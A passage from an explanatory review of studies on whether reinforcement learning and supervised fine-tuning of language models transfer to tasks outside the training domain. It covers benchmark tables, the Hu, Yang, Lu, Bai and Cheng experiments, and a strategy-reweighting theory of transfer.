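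| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |

The warm-up protected performance in the environments it covered, even though the WebShop and ALFWorld examples included failed attempts. (A separate comparison in the paper gives lower scores for the third row, but the fall is still smaller with the warm-up.) On Sokoban, however, the success rate held steady or improved without the warm-up and fell by about a third with it.

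The Sokoban score was slightly higher after the warm-up than without it and dropped only during RL, so a developer who tested the model before RL would have seen no problem. This is decent evidence that preparation can narrow later generalisation, but it comes from a single uncovered environment and one 8-billion-parameter model, and the final scores differ by only about four points.

Liu and colleagues recommend a broad warm-up mixture when the eventual tasks are unknown. They found that letting the agent reason step by step before acting helped preserve its performance in unseen environments, though it did not always improve performance in the training environment. Adding irrelevant details to the agent's observations during RL, such as the colour of a wall, also helped in several cases. When the warmed-up model was trained with RL on WebShop, adding these details raised its final ALFWorld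 score from 17.0% to 25.8%, above its score before RL. Its Sokoban score rose from 9.0% to 11.8%, which recovered only about half of the loss during RL.

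## Results outside the training domain

Gains and losses outside the training domain show up only when researchers test a model on tasks it has not practised. Liu and colleagues found their warmed-up model's performance drop on Sokoban through such a test. Researchers measure these changes by giving the same unfamiliar tasks to a tuned model and to the model it started from.

### What a fair comparison needs

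Testing whether RL improves reasoning outside the training domain requires comparing the trained model with the exact checkpoint on which RL began, so that the two differ only in the RL. It also requires a full list of the training domains. If a model described as trained on mathematics was also trained on code, a higher coding score isn't transfer. Many released models were trained on a mixture of domains, so a run on a single domain gives clearer evidence.

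Prompts and answer formats also affect scores outside the training domain. RL usually rewards answers that a program can read, so a tuned model may do better in any subject where the test uses a similar checker. Some of ProRL's apparent advantage in Wu and colleagues' retest could have come from this formatting effect. Readable answers are useful to users, but they are not evidence of better reasoning in the new domain.

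Multiple-choice tests are a useful check because guessing has a known average score, which is 25% with four options per question. A model that scores well below that is probably failing to give answers in a form the checker accepts, so a rise from 10% to 20% is weak evidence that it knows more. The test problems should also be absent from the pretraining data. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems.

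### Eighteen released models

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 released RL-tuned models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. They began with 466 models on Hugging Face and kept 12 that had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and publicly documented RL data. They then added a coding model trained with very little data and larger versions of the chosen models, up to 32 billion parameters.

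Four of the benchmarks test mathematics, seven test code and five test knowledge-intensive tasks, such as answering medical, legal and financial questions. Hu and colleagues call mathematics and code "structured" because their solutions follow definite logical steps, and knowledge-intensive tasks "unstructured" because they require more interpretation and background knowledge. Most of the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions or to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the results mainly concern RL on models with such training.

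For each model, the average change over a group of tests is

Δ = Σ NₜRₜ(Aₜ − Bₜ) / Σ NₜRₜ

where Aₜ and Bₜ are the tuned and starting models' accuracy on test t, Nₜ is the number of problems and Rₜ is the number of times the model attempted each one. Across the 18 models, this change averaged +2.9 points in the training domains and −3.2 points outside them. Ten models improved in their own domains and six improved elsewhere. In 13 of the 18, the change was better in the training domain than outside it.

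The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Three of the models are versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, built on Qwen2.5-Coder. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 67.3% before RL, but the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored only 0.5% and 5.0%, rising to 76.8% and 81.7% after RL. Larger coding models are unlikely to be that much worse at basic Python, so before RL they were probably answering in the wrong format. Hu and colleagues used each model's default chat template and system prompt, which may not have suited models that had never learned to follow instructions. Without these three models, the average gain in the training domains falls to 0.2 points and the average loss elsewhere grows to 4.1.

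When an average is weighted by the number of problems in each test, one large test can outweigh several others. Outside coding, the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model improved on six of nine tests, and its GSM8K score rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. Its weighted average change across the nine was still −23.3 points, mainly because its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, fell from 61.7% to 17.5%.

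Five of the models share one starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which makes them easier to compare:

| Tuned model | RL domain | Change in that domain | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | Mathematics | +4.3 | −1.3 |
| Open-RS3 | Mathematics | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| DeepCoder | Code | +4.6 | +4.0 |
| ZR1 | Mathematics and code | +2.8 | −5.5 |

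Even from the same starting model, RL on mathematics could slightly help or slightly harm performance in other domains, depending on the data and settings. ZR1's loss came from the financial test, FinBench, where its score fell from 52.0% to 26.6%, while it improved on the other four knowledge-intensive tests.

Grouping the models by training domain suggests that training on mathematics improves performance on code, and vice versa. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points on mathematics and 4.8 on code. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics, though these averages include the three Absolute Zero models. Across all the models trained on mathematics, code or both, scores on knowledge-intensive tests fell by an average of 0.3 points.

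Hu and colleagues also report transfer in the opposite direction, with gains of 21.4 points on mathematics and 12.2 on code for models trained on unstructured domains. The individual scores don't support this as a general pattern. Fino1-8B, trained on finance, fell from 32.3% to 22.7% on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, and its larger successor, Fin-o1-14B, fell from 67.5% to 22.1% on the 2024 AIME. The largest gains came from a Llama model that the study classes as trained on instruction following, which rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on the 2024 AIME. Because the study compares released checkpoints, it can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of other changes developers made between them.

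### Training on one domain at a time

For a cleaner test, Hu and colleagues ran GRPO three times on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the same settings. Each run made one pass over 40,000 problems from a single domain. The knowledge-intensive set covered many subjects but left out mathematics, code and questions that only required recalling a fact. The table shows single-attempt scores on 10 of the 16 tests:

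| Test | Subject | Before RL | Mathematics RL | Code RL | Knowledge RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 27.9% | 31.9% | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.8% | 18.3% |
| HumanEval | Code | 65.2% | 68.9% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| BigCodeBench | Code | 11.2% | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.0% |
| PubMedQA | Medicine | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
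| MedQA | Medicine | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| LegalBench | Law | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench | Finance | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| TabFact | Facts in tables | 66.8% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 65.8% |

RL on mathematics raised scores on six of the seven coding tests. RL on code did not clearly help with mathematics, and its effect on coding was uneven, raising the BigCodeBench score by 14 points but lowering the HumanEval score by 12.

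None of the three runs produced a statistically significant gain across the domains it was not trained on, and the mathematics and code runs produced significant losses. All three models did worse on FinBench and MedQA, but they did better on PubMedQA, and their LegalBench scores hardly changed.

The knowledge run did worse overall on the knowledge-intensive medical, legal and financial benchmarks, even though its average reward on its training questions rose by 71%. It improved slightly on mathematics. In this group of tasks, practice in one subject may be a poor predictor of performance in another.

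Hu and colleagues suggest that transfer between domains depends on how similar their reasoning is. To measure similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve up to 100 problems from each benchmark and used GPT-4o to label every step, for example as planning, calculation or checking. They compared how often each kind of step occurred using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks.

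These figures are consistent with the transfer from mathematics to code. But the divergence is the same in both directions, so it doesn't explain why code RL failed to help with mathematics. The labels also describe solutions by a much stronger model, which may solve the problems differently from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Whether RL on mathematics improved results in other domains depended on the starting model. Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 on everything else. The distilled Qwen model had lost 1.8 points outside mathematics. The gap between the change in mathematics and the change elsewhere was about the same for both models, so Hu and colleagues conclude that weak transfer is inherent in RL, even though only the Llama model improved outside mathematics.

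Llama's average also hides two large changes. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. The RL training used mathematics problems, which teach little medicine, so it more likely changed how Llama approached the medical questions or presented its answers than its medical knowledge.

A longer mathematics run on the distilled Qwen model widened the gap between mathematics and other domains. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.7 points on mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. However, the MATH-500 scores raise doubts about this run. They were between 72.6% and 73.0% at four checkpoints, compared with 84.2% before RL and 87.1% in the main mathematics run. Scores on GSM8K and AMC 2023 rose. Such a large and uniform drop on MATH-500 may come from a change in scoring, although Hu and colleagues don't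 report one.

### Four training domains and one base model

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found much more transfer to mathematics. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been fine-tuned, and trained it with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which. The puzzle set mixed 36 other types of task. The table shows the score on each test at the first and last training steps:

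| RL domain | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6% → 66.3% | 10.7% → 19.6% | 21.3% → 30.3% | 2.1% → 5.9% |
| Science | 41.8% → 62.6% | 9.6% → 36.9% | 22.3% → 25.9% | 1.5% → 3.9% |
| Logic | 36.4% → 60.6% | 8.1% → 21.5% | 21.1% → 97.7% | 2.8% → 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 40.2% → 58.4% | 10.7% → 29.2% | 20.1% → 32.9% | 2.3% → 29.0% |

Training on any of the four domains raised the MATH-500 score by 18 to 26 points. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which contain no algebra or geometry, raised it almost as much as training on mathematics problems. Logic and puzzle scores, however, improved greatly only with training on the same domain. Training on other domains added at most 13 points on logic and 4 on puzzles.

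Yang and colleagues suggest that almost any RL could bring out Qwen's mathematical skill because mathematics was common in its pretraining data, whereas logic and puzzles were rarer. This explanation fits the arithmetic experiments in which RL extended a skill to school problems only when pretraining had included enough of them. But Yang and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so they could not test the explanation directly.

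Some of the gain may come from Qwen3 learning to finish its answers and present them correctly, which any of the four kinds of RL could have taught it. In earlier experiments, even random rewards or a different prompt raised Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score. The scores also warrant some caution, because the model trained on mathematics alone scores 66.3% on MATH-500 in the table but 82.8% in a later part of the same study. The four starting scores should be nearly equal, but they differ by more than five points.

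GPQA's science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored about 10% before RL and still scored below 25% after RL on mathematics or logic, so those gains give almost no evidence of better scientific reasoning. RL on science raised the score to 36.9%, which guessing can't easily explain.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two domains in succession. This tests separately whether earlier training helps a model learn a new domain and whether later training makes it forget an old one. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. After further RL on mathematics, its score fell to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8% on GPQA and kept its mathematics score.

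A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored only 63.8% on logic, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone. Logic was the last subject it trained on, so forgetting can't explain this effect of order. The earlier training must have made logic harder to learn. Mixing the three domains in a single run avoided this, with scores of 80.4% on mathematics, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic. The mixture did best on science and logic, but some of the sequences did slightly better on mathematics.

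### Causal questions at three levels

Broad benchmarks make it hard to tell knowledge from reasoning. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for outside knowledge by stating every relevant probability in the question. Each question describes a network of 10 variables, some of which influence others. Every variable is either 0 or 1, and the model has to calculate the probability of each value for one of them.

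The questions come at three levels. Imagine a garden where rain affects whether a sprinkler runs and both can wet the grass:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Association | The sprinkler is on. How likely is it that it rained? |
| Intervention | Someone switches the sprinkler on. How likely is it that the grass gets wet? |
| Counterfactual | The grass is wet. How likely is it that it would have been wet if someone had kept the sprinkler off? |

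Lu and colleagues trained models on one level of causal question and tested them on the others, so the type of question changed while the subject stayed the same. This is a smaller change than moving from mathematics to law, but the difference between levels still matters. For example, seeing a sprinkler on gives evidence about the weather, but switching it on by hand does not, and a model that treats the two as the same will get many answers wrong.

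The models were Qwen2.5-Instruct with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the reward depended on giving the right probabilities to within 0.01, and the rest depended on the format. The training and test questions used different networks.

The smallest model improved mainly on easy questions. After RL on association questions, its score on intervention questions rose from 35.3% to 73.9% for easy ones, but only from 6.3% to 7.8% for medium ones. With the same training, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 32.9% to 79.6% on medium questions and from 14.4% to 46.7% on hard ones.

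The written answers help explain the difference. To answer most questions, a model must add up probabilities over the possible values of other variables, a step called marginalisation. Before RL, the 3-billion-parameter model often tried this but rarely got it right. After RL, at least 80% of its sampled answers at every level stated a result without doing the calculation. The model's unreliable attempts had earned little reward, so RL made them less frequent instead of more accurate.

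The larger models kept calculating and more often summed over one or two variables at a time, which avoids long expressions. In samples of 80 answers per level from the 7-billion-parameter model, the share with an error in the derivation fell from 40% to 16% on intervention questions and from 68% to 50% on association questions. Another language model, o4-mini, labelled these errors, and one of the researchers agreed with it in 25 of 30 cases. The drop in derivation errors is better evidence of improved reasoning than a higher final score alone.

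Final scores on counterfactual questions can be very misleading. One correct way to answer these questions is to build two linked copies of the network, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world. Lu and colleagues found no attempt at this in the answers they read, either before or after RL. Adding instructions for the method to the prompt barely changed the results.

After RL on intervention questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on counterfactual questions rose from 38.0% to 65.9%. The observation and the intervention measurably changed the answer in only 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual test questions, so a model can often answer correctly without the proper method. After the same training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 37.2% on the full set but only 6.3% on those 712. Lu and colleagues therefore exclude the other questions from their main analysis.

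### Keeping a skill and gaining one

If a tuned model scores higher than before on an unfamiliar task, it may have gained a skill, unless a change in answer format or a shortcut explains the improvement. If its score is unchanged, it has kept a skill it already had. This matters to a developer who wants to improve a model's mathematics without damaging its other uses, but it is not evidence that mathematical reasoning transfers.

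The table compares each RL-tuned model with its own starting model. The figures for Hu and colleagues are averages weighted by the number of problems:

| Study | Starting model | RL domain | Test domain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | Code and knowledge-intensive tasks | −1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | Code and knowledge-intensive tasks | +1.4 |
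| Hu and colleagues | OREAL-32B-SFT | Mathematics | Code and knowledge-intensive tasks | 0.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Logic | Mathematics | +24.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | Puzzles | +3.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Association questions | Intervention questions | +23.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Association questions | Intervention questions | +38.7 |
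| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Association questions | Intervention questions | +10.0 |

Gains are largest when the starting model already had some of the skill or the new task was similar to the old one. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained less than the smaller ones partly because it started at 84.3%. On the hard intervention questions, where it had more room to improve, its score rose from 44.6% to 77.8%.

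An average change near zero can hide large drops on individual tasks. After RL on mathematics, OREAL-32B's average score on other tasks barely changed, but its HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 10.4% and its BigCodeBench score from 15.4% to zero. These drops might again come from unusable answers rather than lost skill. Either way, someone using the model to write code would get worse results, so a claim that RL preserves other skills needs separate scores for each task.

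None of these models has more than 32 billion parameters, and the effect of size is unclear even within that range. In the causal experiments, larger models' performance usually dropped less when the test level differed from the training level. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models transfer no better, but their evidence is weak. They write that the in-domain gain grows by 16.5% more than the out-of-domain gain as models get larger, but the difference in their table is only 1.58 points. Some of the pairs also differ in more than size. For example, the smaller finance model started from Llama and the larger one from Qwen3.

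### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

A common summary of this research is that SFT memorises and RL generalises, after the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. According to Lu and colleagues, that paper compared the two methods on new variants of text and visual reasoning tasks. Lu and colleagues cite it and related work as evidence that SFT is useful preparation and that RL can greatly improve generalisation.

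Their own results support a narrower conclusion. In their main comparison, the RL models wrote out their reasoning, while SFT trained models to give the answer directly. The table shows scores on association questions for models trained on intervention questions:

| Model size | Reasoning, before RL | Reasoning, after RL | Direct answer, before SFT | Direct answer, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
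| 3 billion | 16.9% | 38.4% | 24.3% | 41.8% |
| 7 billion | 23.9% | 60.1% | 7.2% | 49.4% |
| 32 billion | 66.5% | 81.9% | 41.4% | 60.7% |

RL gave the two larger models better final scores than SFT did, but SFT added more points to both. The 32-billion-parameter model also scored higher when it reasoned without further training than when it answered directly after SFT. Much of RL's advantage in this experiment therefore came from letting the model use reasoning skill it already had. The 3-billion-parameter model started with poor reasoning skill, and its final score was slightly higher with SFT.

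SFT also did better than RL on some tests at the same level as the training. Lu and colleagues found that RL had an advantage on association and intervention questions in models with at least 7 billion parameters, but had no advantage on counterfactual questions at any model size. RL had little to strengthen on counterfactual questions because none of the models used the right method to begin with.

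Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, made a closer comparison, in which both methods used written reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models trained on mathematics, either by GRPO or by imitating solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. Their benchmark separates five skills: calculating, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. It tests all five in mathematics, physics and code, and all except calculating in tasks that need little reasoning, such as writing.

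RL produced fairly even results across the five skills, while SFT often raised one and lowered others. For example, SFT roughly tripled a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding errors in mathematics but lowered its scores for listing cases and simulation. At 14 billion parameters, SFT reduced calculation, simulation and especially factual recall below the base model's level. Neither method transferred well from mathematics to the tasks that need little reasoning.

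An even profile is evidence that a model has kept its skills, but it doesn't show how much the model has gained. Bai and colleagues present most of these results as charts of the balance between skills, which make the size of the gains harder to judge than a table of scores would.

The paper attributes the difference to the training objective, because RL and SFT changed a similar share of the model's parameters by similar amounts. That comparison needs checking, because the paper's table lists 1.44 billion changed parameters as about 98% of the total, which can't be right for a 14-billion-parameter model. The source of the training solutions may also matter, since only the SFT solutions came from another model.

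Bai and colleagues took their 14-billion-parameter models from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan, Li and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. According to Bai and colleagues, the earlier study found that mathematical training by either method lowered performance on non-reasoning tasks, though RL lowered it less.

The type of solution also changes how well SFT generalises. Bai and colleagues compared two 14-billion-parameter models, one trained on mathematical solutions from a teacher that wrote long reasoning first and the other on solutions from a teacher that answered more directly. The model trained on short solutions was strong at calculation but weak at most other skills. The model trained on long solutions was more balanced, and the difference was especially clear in physics, which neither set of solutions covered.

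The starting model also affects the result, since training to imitate text with inserted thoughts helped Llama-3-8B but harmed Qwen3-8B. Comparing RL and SFT on one Qwen model can therefore show which method works better from that checkpoint with those solutions, but the ranking may change with a different checkpoint or different solutions.

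## Why the same training helps one task and harms another

The same RL data can make one model better at a task and another worse. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of these, one model improved and the other got worse. They explain this with a theory in which RL mainly changes how often a model chooses each way of solving a problem.

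### One set of problems, two starting models

Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each. The table shows scores before and after RL on two mathematics tests and eight others:

| Test | Subject | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| CodeContests | Competitive programming | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
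| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| HaluEval | Spotting false answers | 35.8% → 29.1% | 61.2% → 60.2% |

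Both models also scored lower on two safety benchmarks. On one of them, WildGuardTest, Qwen fell from 74.0% to 66.3%.

Qwen3-14B-Base was a base model when RL began, whereas Gemma's developers had already trained it to follow instructions ("IT" stands for "instruction-tuned"). The models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the comparison shows that the starting model matters but not which difference is responsible.

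Some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to answer in the expected way. For example, its CoQA score rose to 53.6%, about where Gemma's was before RL. Gemma also learned less from the mathematics problems, gaining 2 points on MATH-500 compared with Qwen's 12.

A model can lose points without losing knowledge. One ToolUse question asks for five facts about axolotls. Before RL, Qwen wrote a single correct request to the right tool. After RL, it wrote the same request, then invented further exchanges and repeated the request, so the scorer marked it wrong. A HaluEval example looks more like worse judgement. Given a passage that dates *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, the tuned model accepted the false claim that *First for Women* started earlier, which the original model had rejected.

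When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's RL data, its CodeContests score reached 30.2% and its ACPBench score 72.1%, both higher than with mathematics alone. But its ToolUse and IFEval scores fell slightly further.

### Fewer strategies per question

To see what RL had changed, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers before and after the mathematics run. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and drew 16 answers per question from each version. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the main strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one. A related model, GPT-5.6-Sol, checked the labels.

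The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, eight of the original model's 16 answers used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list), six compared every pair of numbers and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 answers used binary search.

Yet 12.7% of the tuned model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On another coding question, all 16 of the original model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the tuned model's 16 answers used binary search.

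This doesn't show that RL created new strategies, because 16 answers are too few to include every strategy a model can use. A strategy that the model uses 5% of the time is missing from 44% of sets of 16 answers (0.95¹⁶). Suppose a model uses one strategy 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. Its 16 answers would contain 3.24 strategies on average, the same as Qwen's figure before RL. If this model answered again with no further training, about 8.8% of the new answers would use a strategy missing from the first 16. Chance could therefore account for much of the 12.7%, and the rest could come from RL making some rare strategies more common.

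### A two-stage model of transfer

Cheng and colleagues represent reasoning as two decisions. The model chooses a strategy z for a problem x, then carries it out to reach an answer. Its chance of success is

P(success on x) = Σ P(z | x) · R(x, z)

where the sum covers only the strategies that are valid for the problem. P(z | x) is the probability of choosing strategy z, and R(x, z) is the probability of a correct answer once the model has chosen it. RL can raise the total by improving either the choice or the execution.

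When RL changes how often a model uses a strategy on a training problem, the effect on a new problem depends on the overlap, c, which measures how similarly the model represents the two problems. If RL multiplies the strategy's probability on the training problem by r, it multiplies the strategy's weight on the new problem by rᶜ. For example, if a strategy becomes four times as likely on the training problem, an overlap of 0.5 doubles its weight on the new one, and an overlap of zero leaves it unchanged. The factors from all the training problems are multiplied together, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one.

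The transfer theorem describes where this process ends if training runs to convergence with a KL penalty close to zero. For each strategy, add up the new problem's overlap with every training problem on which that strategy is valid. Only the strategies with the highest total survive, and they keep their original proportions. If S is the set of surviving strategies and V is the set that is valid for the new problem, the probability of choosing a valid strategy becomes

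P₀(S ∩ V) / P₀(S)

where P₀ is the probability under the starting model.

Suppose a starting model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B equally. C disappears, and dividing the other two probabilities by 0.8 makes them sum to one. The last two columns show pass@16 on a problem that only the given strategy can solve, assuming the model always carries it out correctly:

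| Strategy | Probability before RL | After RL | Pass@16 before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.625 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.375 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 97.2% | 0% |

The same training therefore improves performance on a task that needs B and ruins it on one that needs C. It also slightly lowers performance on a task that accepts either A or C, because the probability of choosing a valid strategy falls from 0.70 to 0.625.

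A strategy can disappear even if it works on most of the training problems. Suppose ten training problems each have an overlap of 0.1 with the new one. If A and B each work on eight of them and C works on seven, A and B each total 0.8 and C totals 0.7, so C disappears.

A larger penalty makes the result less extreme. In this ten-problem example, a KL coefficient of 0.1 would leave C with a probability of about 0.084, so pass@16 on a problem that needs C would be about 76%. At 0.01, C's probability would be about 1 in 88,000. With no penalty, RL would reduce variety even among the valid strategies for a training problem, leaving only the one most probable at the start.

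### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem treats the model's representations of problems as fixed, so training changes only the weights that turn those representations into choices. It also assumes that the representations of different training problems don't overlap. Cheng and colleagues say a weaker condition is enough: no representation can be a weighted combination of the others. But even that requires at least 48,000 dimensions for 48,000 problems, whereas a model of this size typically represents each token with a few thousand numbers.

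The theory also uses exact average gradients instead of estimates from sampled answers, so it lets RL strengthen strategies that a real run would almost certainly never sample.

To calculate scores on new problems, Cheng and colleagues assume that practice on the training problems doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy elsewhere. This is perhaps their least realistic assumption. In the artificial rewriting language, much of the early progress came from making single steps more reliable. Training on mathematics could plausibly also make the arithmetic in a physics question more reliable, and the theory wouldn't account for that gain.

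A bigger problem is that nobody has measured the overlaps, or the full set of valid strategies, for Qwen and Gemma. Without these measurements, any rise or fall in a score can be explained afterwards by saying that training favoured the right or wrong strategies. The theory shows that changes in strategy choice could produce the mixed results, but it didn't predict which of the 14 tests would improve.

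Cheng and colleagues also forecast Qwen's scores under longer training. They fitted two curves to its scores over the first 200 steps, one a straight line in the logarithm of computation and the other S-shaped, and then continued training to step 350. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Even a good record of a model's progress so far may therefore be a poor guide to its later performance outside the training domain.

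### Why coverage grows on some tasks and shrinks on others

The same reweighting can widen or narrow coverage. Cheng and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to each problem from both versions of each model:

| Model | RL data | Test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mathematics | BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Qwen | Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
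| Qwen | Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen | Mathematics and code | CodeContests | 19.7% → 31.6% | 63.1% → 60.5% |
| Gemma | Mathematics | BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |
| Gemma | Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |

The coverage theorem explains why pass@1 poorly predicts pass@1024. With N attempts, coverage depends mainly on problems whose success rate is around 1/N. Raising a problem's success rate from 30% to 60% doubles its pass@1 but changes its pass@1024 by almost nothing. Raising the rate from 0.01% to 1% adds only about one percentage point to pass@1 but increases pass@1024 from about 10% to nearly 100%.

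RL increases coverage when it strengthens rare strategies that solve many unsolved problems, but reduces coverage when it removes the only valid strategies for problems the model used to solve. For example, suppose RL removes every valid strategy for at least 20% of the problems in a test. If the starting model had more than about a 0.29% chance of choosing a valid strategy on each of at least 95% of the problems, then by the theorem, pass@1024 must fall by more than 10 points.

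The clearest case of a lost strategy is a CodeContests problem that asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs of up to 100,000 numbers. Before RL, Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the numbers first, which makes the calculation fast. After RL on mathematics and code, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs were too slow. That drop is too large to be sampling noise. RL on the same data also raised the number of successes on another problem from 0 to 74. Overall, the tuned model stopped solving 22 problems and started solving 12 others.

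Gemma's BoxNet results show how pass@1 can fall while coverage grows. After RL, Gemma produced 2,819 fewer correct answers to the 16 problems it could already solve, but 1,011 correct answers to 14 that it had not solved before. On one of these 14, where three coloured boxes must be moved to their targets, its correct answers rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024. The example plan from before RL delivered only one box, while the one from after RL delivered all three.

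Zero successes in 1,024 attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.29%, so Gemma may already have had the necessary planning strategy before RL. If so, RL made that strategy hundreds of times more common. The theory can describe such a change without any new strategy, but these counts don't rule out that Gemma learned one during RL.

The AIME results are much weaker evidence. Qwen's score fell on the 2024 test because of two problems. Before RL, it had solved one of them three times and the other once, and it solved neither after RL. Its score rose on the 2025 test also because of two problems, one of which it solved only once after RL. A statistical test gives p = 0.5 for each year, so neither change is distinguishable from chance.

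### Imitation keeps only the demonstrated strategies

Cheng and colleagues apply the same framework to SFT. RL can reward any strategy that reaches the right answer, but SFT teaches only the strategies in the example solutions. If A and B both work on the training problems but the teacher always uses B, the theorem predicts that SFT will move all the probability to B. A new task that needs B then becomes easy, but the model fails at one that needs A, because the probability of A falls from 0.5 to zero. RL would instead have raised it to 0.625.

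SFT can therefore do better or worse than RL, depending on how well the teacher's strategies suit the new task. In the experiments, Qwen and Gemma both imitated 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. Qwen's AIME 2024 score reached 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after RL, and its GPQA-Diamond score reached 56.1%. Outside mathematics, Qwen's scores rose on four tests and fell on ten, while Gemma's fell on all 14.

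The teacher belongs to the same family as the Qwen student, so its strategies may have been closer to Qwen's than to Gemma's. Gemma had also already learned to follow instructions, so it had more existing ability that the training could damage.

The size of the losses also needs checking. After SFT, both models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which asks for a yes or no, so they were almost certainly not giving answers the scorer could read. The direction of these results fits the claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), but a score of zero is weak evidence of what a model has forgotten.

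### Staying close to the starting model

Another explanation may be how far training moves a model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose in *RL's Razor* that RL causes less forgetting than SFT because, of the many ways to solve a new task, it tends to find one close to the starting model.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. At the same level of success on the new task, RL preserved much more of the earlier performance. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

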